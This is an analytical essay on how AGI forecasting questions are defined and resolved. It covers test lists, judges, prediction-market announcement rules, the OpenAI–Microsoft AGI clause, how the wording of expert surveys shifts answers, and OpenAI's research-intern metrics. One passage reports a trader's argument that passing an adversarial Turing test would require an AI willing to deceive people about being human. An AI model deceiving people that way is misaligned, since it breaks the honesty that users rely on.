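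Adding up points reopens the question of how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which a list of tests had at least settled. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objected to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage would get nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubted that we should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new between sessions. Many models work around this weakness by keeping a lot of text in context or looking things up, which he regards as faking a lasting memory.

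An AI scores 100% only if it gets full marks in all ten areas, so the date it reaches that threshold depends on whichever area takes longest. A 90% threshold is easier to reach, but a system with no long-term memory storage could pass it. The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for memory storage, so the trend in the total gives no reason to expect the last ten points by then.

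## AGI decided by a person, a panel or a company

A question that depends on a list of tests can go out of date, or stay unresolved because nobody runs the last test. Some question writers avoid both problems by naming a person, panel or company to decide whether AGI has arrived. The judge can consider evidence that nobody thought of when the question opened, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide as well as how the technology will develop.

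### Asking a philosopher

The Forecasting Research Institute tried both methods in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. The contestants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts in AI and other fields. Hadshar describes two of the questions in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

The first question was when the public would know of a single AI system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve the interview-level problems in APPS, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. This is roughly Barnett's list from Metaculus, with the video game in place of the model car. The second question was the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm the existence of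 AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date a system passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

To compare the two, we can assume that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' probability then reaches 50% on the Bostrom question in about 2077, 17 years after their median for the tests. The experts' probability reaches 50% in about 2056, ten years after their median for the tests.

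Hadshar infers that the superforecasters saw the four tests as a lower bar than Bostrom's AGI. That is plausible, but the gap between the forecasts could also come from doubts about Bostrom as the judge. He might take years to be convinced, or might refuse to use the word "AGI" because he dislikes it. He would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs that long needs another judge to replace him. The Bostrom question also drew only about half as many experts as the question about the tests. Only five of them were AI experts, and their 9% for 2030 was higher than the 5% that AI experts gave the four tests by 2029.

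The wording also mattered less than who answered. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weaker list and 2040 for the stricter one. The tournament's list was between the two in difficulty, but the superforecasters' median for it was 20 years later than the Metaculus median for the stricter list.

A survey after the tournament asked about two more definitions. For the superforecasters, the chances by 2070 compare as follows.

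| Event by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests | Over 50% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | About 42%, by the same even spread |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or AI transforms the world as much as that would | 13% |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% |

The forecasters were probably inconsistent in the middle two rows. Taken literally, their answers imply that if Bostrom has affirmed AGI by 2070, there is at least a two-thirds chance that AI still can't cheaply replace human labour. In the same survey, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it a 50% chance or better by 2070. Respondents were not rewarded for accuracy and did not discuss the survey in teams.

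The tournament's organisers could not practically wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. To win, a contestant therefore had to predict other people's predictions of what Bostrom would say about AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that chaining forecasts in this way adds layers of indirection.

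The Bostrom question does have one big practical advantage, because somebody can settle it by asking him instead of recruiting judges for a two-hour Turing test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the first part of the question resolves in 2030.

### Market creators and "industry experts"

On Manifold, the user who created a market usually judges it and may also trade in it. The "weak AGI" market discussed earlier borrowed Metaculus' weaker list and also required "industry experts" to agree. Its creator ruled on what the experts thought while betting on "no".

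Traders on Manifold disliked the arrangement. One wrote that asking industry experts was like asking a car salesman how good the car is, and wanted a scientific test instead. Another replied that researchers were finding intelligence much harder to define and test than they had expected, and that ChatGPT had already beaten some versions of the Turing test. A third asked what would happen if the experts agreed that a system was weak AGI but it clearly couldn't play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under the market's text the answer would be "no", because "yes" requires the system to satisfy the list and the experts to agree. But in his replies the creator mentioned only his judgement and the experts' majority, and another trader concluded that the strict list no longer applied. The creator conceded that "majority of industry experts" was vague and promised to use common sense. In March 2025 the market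 stood at 29% for "yes", and he was due to rule on it when it closed on 1 January 2026.

The salesman objection assumes that insiders will exaggerate, while the creator bet on the opposite. Both the traders and the creator were forecasting the experts' psychology, so we can't tell from a price of 29% how much of the doubt was about machines rather than about the experts.

In another market, traders bet on the year in which AI will reach human level at mental work. Its creator began by telling people to ask questions before trading, so that a technicality would not decide the market. He noted that people once thought grandmaster chess would require AGI, and chose as his standard the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person who works online. He ruled that an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human doesn't count. He also would not take a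 company's word that its AI met the standard, and would "err on the side of disbelieving".

The market's creator also made passing a long, adversarial Turing test a necessary condition. A trader objected that an honest AI would fail, because it would say no if a judge asked whether it was human. On that reading, the market was forecasting AGI willing to deceive people. The creator first answered that role-play isn't dishonesty, then suggested telling the human participants to pose as machines too, so that the question would no longer help the judge. The trader replied that nobody would ever run such a test.

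A better suggestion from the discussion was to ask whether managers hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI to people. Surveys and payroll data could help answer that, though the question writer would still have to choose which jobs count and what share of them is enough. The creator traded in this market as well, but promised to explain his reasoning and to hand the decision to someone else if necessary, which is about as fair as a market decided by one person can be. Still, early traders had to bet before the rules were set.

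### Betting on an announcement

Real-money prediction markets need a verdict that losing traders will accept, so several wait for a company to announce AGI. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, listed in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, resolves "yes" if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline. OpenAI is the only source for the verdict. Around April 2026, traders gave such an announcement a 15% chance of coming before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

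The contract's title refers to achieving AGI, but the contract resolves on whether OpenAI announces it. It would resolve "no" if OpenAI built an AGI without announcing it, and "yes" if OpenAI announced one it didn't have. A newspaper that reported a 44% chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 would be describing the title rather than the event that traders are betting on. The Manifold market *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* is accurately named. Its criteria include a definition of AGI, but the definition doesn't affect the resolution, because only OpenAI's statement on release counts.

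Kalshi drafted a second contract, on any company, more carefully. As Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows, a company must officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. Polymarket's version accepts an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" that it has created AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but Polymarket will also use a consensus of credible reporting. Traders put about $907,000 into the 2024 edition, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*

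ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed a 12% chance in June 2026 and noted that Polymarket had no rule for conflicts between its sources. Polymarket settles this contract through UMA's "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed outcome unless somebody puts up money to dispute it. Holders of UMA's token vote on disputes.

In September 2026, OpenAI came very close to making such an announcement. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman's answer that no contract depended on the term any more and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended by welcoming everyone to the AGI era.

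This statement probably fails Kalshi's any-company rule, because saying that we are entering an era is different from saying that OpenAI has developed AGI. It also looks too weak for Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, since Brockman had just passed up an invitation to make the claim formally. Polymarket's wording is the most open to dispute. A company's president at its own briefing is surely an official representative, so the disagreement would be over whether he announced anything.

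Press reports differed on what Brockman meant. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took him to mean that AGI had arrived. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported only that the model might mark the arrival of AGI. Rakt (2026), in *L'intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique*, presented the claim as Brockman's personal opinion. A resolver who needed a consensus of credible reporting would not find one here, so "no" seems the safer ruling. If Brockman had said "we have built AGI", all three contracts might have paid out, even though the model would have been the same.

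Traders on the any-company contract also seem to be forecasting what companies will say more than what machines will be able to do. In June 2026, they gave a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply that if no company had announced AGI by the end of 2028, the chance of an announcement in the next two years would be only 25% (9 points out of the remaining 36). One might expect the chance of reaching AGI not to fall so much after a delay, since the technology would have had more time to advance. An announcement could become much less likely, because companies that hadn't used the word by 2029 might have decided not to use it. This evidence is only suggestive, because traders who expect AI either to reach AGI soon or to stop improving could produce the same prices.

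Kalshi bans trading by anyone with material non-public information about the outcome. An employee who had seen a draft press release could make money on this contract without knowing anything about AI.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, an announcement of AGI by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end with AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this provision to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is reasonable as a mission statement but leaves much room for legal dispute.

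| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter gave a general definition | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depended on AGI | Nobody |

The profit figure comes from The Information, a technology news site. It reported in December 2024 that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors. The site relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies had not disclosed the agreement. The other changes appear in the companies' own announcements.

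Accountants can count profit, but the reported test was the *ability* to generate it, so somebody would have had to project future profits and decide how much of them to credit to the technology. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence. A very popular chatbot full of advertisements could earn $100 billion without matching people at most work, and a real AGI might never earn that much if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

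Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board had a conflict of interest because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

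The panel was an improvement, but it could rule only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so there would be no ruling if OpenAI chose to wait. The announcement did not name the experts or explain how the companies would choose them. In a joint statement in February, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they still did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). An outsider would have had to forecast the verdict without knowing who the experts were or what definition they would apply.

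The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before he signed a deal that depended on it.

In April 2026 the companies removed this dependence. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and Brockman's answer in September supports that reading.

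Both companies were rich and had expert lawyers and a strong reason to get the definition right. They tried a profit figure and a panel before settling on dates. This was probably wise for a contract, since both sides mainly needed to know when payments would stop. A forecaster can't use a fixed date in place of a definition, because the date of AGI is what she is trying to predict.

The change also affected the announcement markets. Before April 2026, declaring AGI would have triggered a review by the panel and perhaps a dispute with a major shareholder. Afterwards, OpenAI could declare it for publicity, and Siegler argues that the term had become marketing with no downside. The chance of an announcement could therefore have changed immediately, without any news about AI itself.

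### A standing council

The judges so far all had a stake in the answer except Bostrom, who might not be available. The project that proposed a shared dictionary of AI terms in 2019 also launched a trial resolution council. Its members were AI researchers who volunteered to settle questions for any forecasting platform and would keep a public record of their verdicts. The organisers did not limit the number of judges, since they could pick some at random for each case. Random selection would make the judges harder to lobby, and forecasters would gain less from studying any one judge's opinions.

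The council was meant for questions that ordinary evidence can't settle. Suppose someone had forecast in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. The methods of 2020 could very probably have done it, but if nobody had built one, a strict resolver would have to mark the forecast wrong. A council could instead rule on whether a competent team would have succeeded.

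*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, names the council in its resolution criteria. One question asks for the council's best estimate of the computing used in the largest training run by a given date. Another asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models from 2024 to 2040, which the government is unlikely to reveal. Both questions have a true numerical answer, which experts can estimate better than a journalist could. The list expresses less confidence in using a council to estimate the risk of human extinction from the first training run of a given size, because the council might know no more than the forecasters.

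AGI is somewhere between these cases. Experts can find out what a system does. Unlike a list of tests written in 2020, they can also take into account that a benchmark has become too easy or that a model failed only because it refused a request. But the meaning of "AGI" isn't a fact they can discover, so two careful councils could agree on every fact and still give different verdicts.

Adding judges reduces the effect of individual mistakes but doesn't correct a bias they all share. If each of three judges independently has a 20% chance of misreading the evidence, a majority vote will be wrong only about 10% of the time. But voting won't help if all three have come to use a stricter meaning of AGI than the forecasters had in mind. Such drift seems likely over a decade, given that many people stopped seeing chess as a test of intelligence once computers mastered it. A forecaster who correctly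 predicted in 2022 what machines could do in 2030 could still be judged wrong because the meaning of AGI had changed.

A council can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and by ruling on imaginary systems before anyone starts forecasting. For example, it could say whether an AI that does all office work but forgets each project after a month would count as AGI. These rulings would give forecasters precedents, although each precedent also makes the council's later decisions a little more like applying a list of tests.

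Having people judge whether AGI has arrived also takes time, and platforms have little to spare. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. It also tells question writers to leave all decisions to those administrators, never to authors or other users, but its two best-known AGI questions allow the author and two experts to decide by vote.

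## How the wording of expert surveys moves the date of human-level AI

Surveys that ask researchers when they expect human-level AI don't need a judge, because nobody has to decide later whether the answers were right. But respondents who will never be scored have little reason to study the definition, and may answer a different question from the one asked.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups, so the surveys also test how wording affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest survey, which 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals answered in October 2023. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, which could have biased the forecast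 dates. This matters less for comparisons between versions, because respondents were assigned to them at random.

The forecasts are three years old and best read as a record of past opinion. Respondents thought AI would have an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2050, but OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

### Every task, or every occupation

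One group forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another forecast "full automation of labor", the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

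The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two definitions seem to describe nearly the same event. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The second definition even refers to an occupation as a "task" that machines could carry out.

| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
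|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants answered the question about tasks (1,714 usable answers) and others the one about occupations (774). No individual respondent therefore has to believe the scenario that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned in *AI Impacts Survey*, in which researchers build AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

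A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report either 2047 or 2116 as the date when researchers expect machines to overtake people. AI Impacts left the answers about occupations out of the main figure in its summary of the 2022 results.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about tasks. The survey assigned the forms at random, and each person kept the same one throughout.

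Respondents asked for years gave 2040, 17 years away, as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task. For respondents asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 2057, 34 years away. Both groups were given the same definition, so this is a much cleaner test of wording than the comparison between tasks and occupations. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

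Nobody knows which of the two question forms gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The published date of 2047 therefore depends partly on this equal weighting.

The 17-year effect is large compared with other differences in the survey. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest. The headline date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but wording doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys used both forms of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

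### The job of AI researcher

Before the question about all occupations, the second group forecast when four jobs would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI researcher came last. AI Impacts noted that the forecast for AI researcher had moved 25 years earlier since 2022, but it was still later than the date for machines doing every task. Respondents also skipped the AI researcher question more often than any other, and almost one in ten of those asked to supply years left it blank.

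Other respondents forecast parts of the same job as separate tasks. They gave AI an even chance of replicating a published machine-learning study without further human input by about 2035, and of conducting a new study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference by about 2042. The survey's date for AI doing every task was 2047, but its date for AI being able to replace an AI researcher was after 2050. These dates are consistent only if the job includes something respondents did not consider a task, such as deciding what is worth studying, or if respondents were answering different questions.

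### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues wrote that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". In their preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". The survey provides some evidence against this. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. They also expected AI researcher, mostly a desk job, to become automatable later than surgeon.

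The preprint also suggests that respondents may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility. The label "full automation of labor" encourages this reading, much as the titles of the Metaculus questions may have led forecasters to overlook the text. A year earlier, the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen". A reader who commented on *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post about the gap, reasoned that adoption follows feasibility after delays from cost and law. That reader had apparently slipped from considering feasibility to considering adoption. The published results can't show how many respondents did the same.

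Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who feared a war or a collapse of research could have given later dates for occupations. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A straight line between the occupation group's 10% and 50% dates gives about a 15% chance by 2047, compared with the task group's 50%. For disruption to account for all of that difference, respondents would have to think it about 70% likely to stop progress within 24 years.

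The order of the questions may matter more. The occupation group had just considered four jobs and tried to name one of the last to be automated. They then probably answered "all occupations" with the date for the hardest job they could think of, whereas nobody had asked the other group to name the hardest task. People may also read "every task" loosely, as nearly every task. An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), shows how much that could matter. It asked attendees at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks people are paid for. The median doubled from 25 years for 90% of tasks to 50 years for 99%.

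The question about AI researchers, though, named a single job, so neither a strict reading of "all" nor the search for the hardest job can explain its result. The remaining possible explanations are that respondents saw a job as more than its tasks, were thinking of adoption, or feared disruption.

The two dates came from different people, so respondents had no conflicting answers of their own to reconcile, unlike the tournament's superforecasters, who apparently failed to reconcile theirs. To find out whether individuals hold both views, a survey would have to ask the same person both questions. To separate the other explanations, it could vary the noun, the assumption about disruption and the earlier questions independently, which would take eight versions. The 2023 survey changed all three at once, so random assignment can show that together they moved the date, but not which of them mattered.

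The survey included a third way of estimating the date, in which researchers said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting each person's rate of progress forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but reaching human level in most research areas is not the same as doing every task.

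### A panel that answers every month

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys and presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a way to address some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, started the panel in 2025 and plans to continue it for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel surveys experts and the general public monthly and also includes superforecasters.

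Surveying the same panel again makes it easier to tell whether people changed their minds or the sample changed. For example, panelists twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The wording was the same, so it can't explain the rise, but repeating a question doesn't help if people misread it each time.

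### A share mistaken for a probability

One early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute's report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

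An expert's best answer can differ greatly from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.15, or about 34%. That is her best answer if the institute scores the squared error, as it did. If it scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two shares.

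Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question took up three and a half pages. One panelist, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread it. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but we still don't know which question most respondents answered.

The institute asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking experts to predict their peers separates a stubborn person's own opinion from the group's. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two, because someone who answers 50% may be unsure about AI or may think the panel will choose at random whatever happens. titotal proposed asking directly for each expert's probability of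 rapid progress, then adding scorable questions about the panel.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario included AI that could do fairly standard jobs in homes and factories, which Bouchard thought less than 0.1% likely by the end of 2030. A panelist who agreed had no lower option to choose. The three scenarios may also have made the slow one look like a cautious baseline, which could have pulled everyone's forecasts upwards.

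### Measurable proxies and a new definition of AGI

LEAP has also asked about more measurable proxies for AI research. In late 2025, these included a programming benchmark, the hiring of junior staff and the value of AI companies per employee. The median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the proxy was clear, the experts' error was visible within weeks, something the 2023 question about AI researchers could not have allowed. But the jump in score was weaker evidence about AI research than it looked. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between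 them.

In April and May 2026 the panel returned to the broad question. Here AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year they expected that agreement, if it happened.

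The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that it does, their median years were 2050 and 2047, respectively. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI reaches 50% later than 2050. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which the panel agrees (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). Experts put 50% of those cases before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so interpolation gives a date of roughly 2057.

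A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from a very good professional to the best person alive, and drops the limit on cost. The panel's date of 2050 is slightly later than the 2047 of the 2023 survey, but the two dates can't show whether expert opinion moved, because different people answered different questions. The older question included physical work, required machines to be cheaper than people, and did not ask whether a panel would agree.

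## OpenAI's automated research intern

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey expected their own job to be automated later than truck driving or surgery. OpenAI has made automating that job a company goal. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI (2025) presented both as internal planning dates, and Altman warned that "we may be totally wrong".

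Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the interns would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. On X, Altman gave the amount as hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI models). An outsider could have checked the deadline but not much else. When a viewer asked about the date of AGI, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

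### Five descriptions of an intern

Over the next ten months, OpenAI and the press explained in more detail what "intern" meant. Heaven (2026) described the system and interviewed Pachocki about it for MIT Technology Review in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Pachocki discussed it again on a podcast that spring, and Chiang published a transcript in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal "according to our measurements".

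| Date | Whose words | What the intern does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Heaven | Takes on a small number of specific research problems "by itself" | Set the goals |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, to Heaven | Does tasks "that would take a person a few days" | Delegate the tasks |
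| Spring 2026 | Pachocki, on the podcast | Works "mostly autonomously" on specific technical ideas, for less time than the full researcher would | Supply the ideas |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Carries out "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work |

OpenAI's September definition kept the March criterion of a few days' work but made it slightly harder by changing "a person" to "a skilled researcher". It dropped the words "autonomous" and "by itself", the mention of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and the aim of speeding up researchers, though the September post discusses that aim at length. It also added that the tasks are well defined and that people direct the work.

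Dropping "autonomous" looks worse compared with Heaven's article than with the original promise, because in October Pachocki used "autonomously" only for the 2028 system. Heaven put "an autonomous AI research intern" in quotation marks, but "by itself" comes from his own explanation of the phrase. The idea behind "well-defined" was not entirely new in September. Pachocki had already said on the podcast that nobody would be able to tell the 2026 system to solve alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), and that the intern would need a more specific task than the full researcher.

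A bigger weakness of the September definition is the word "including", which requires the system to carry out some tasks that take a few days, but not any particular share of them. A system that completed one in twenty would qualify, so OpenAI may have met its goal well before September. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki was already saying in March that AI could complete experiments over a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding. He would not yet let it "design the whole thing", but the September definition does not require that.

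### What OpenAI measured

The most widely repeated figure is that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, mostly by writing and running code. OpenAI counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, so 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent per person running day and night.

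Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported this figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work. But the figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end also adds a full agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully interpreted it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio had been below one until June, so the agents' running time grew very quickly. None of this shows whether OpenAI's system meets the definition, which is about the tasks a system can carry out.

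Spending is an even less direct measure. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not its own costs. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, noticed that the median had climbed steeply in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model had a higher price, part of the increase could reflect the price rather than extra work. The figures are also little help in checking the amount of computing Altman had promised, because OpenAI gave no total.

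Other measurements are relevant to the October aim of speeding up researchers. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing supply had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This is decent evidence that agents help with troubleshooting. To measure how much agents sped up the research itself, OpenAI would need to know how fast it would have gone without them. The company wrote that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers.

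The success rates are the only figures that test the definition directly. OpenAI grouped the tasks researchers gave to agents by how long they would take a person, and used an AI classifier to judge which had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several groups. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the rates cover the work that was easiest to check. Researchers also chose what to delegate, and presumably picked tasks they expected agents to manage. The rates therefore probably overstate how agents would do on a random sample of research tasks. But OpenAI also found that researchers delegated longer and more complex work over time, which makes the rise in success rates more impressive.

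The main text of the post gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days. The tasks it highlights take a person four to eight hours. In October 2025, Pachocki had estimated from programming contests that models could already do tasks of about five hours. Contest problems are much tidier than research, so success on real tasks of that length is still progress, but the intern was supposed to handle tasks several times longer.

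### More than half needed help

According to OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded without intervention at less than half their overall success rate. If they succeeded on 70% of all the tasks, for example, they did so alone on less than 35%. Even if they succeeded on every task, the share completed alone would be below 50%.

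The count doesn't show how often agents *could* have succeeded alone, because an agent that got help might have managed without it. A short clarification and a complete change of plan also count the same. The count covers six months, and for most of that time researchers probably had weaker models than they had by September.

Under Heaven's wording, "by itself", the intervention figure is evidence that OpenAI did not meet the goal, at least for most tasks of this length. The figure is compatible with the wording "under human direction", because an intervention is a form of direction. OpenAI reported the figure and wrote that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", particularly on complex tasks.

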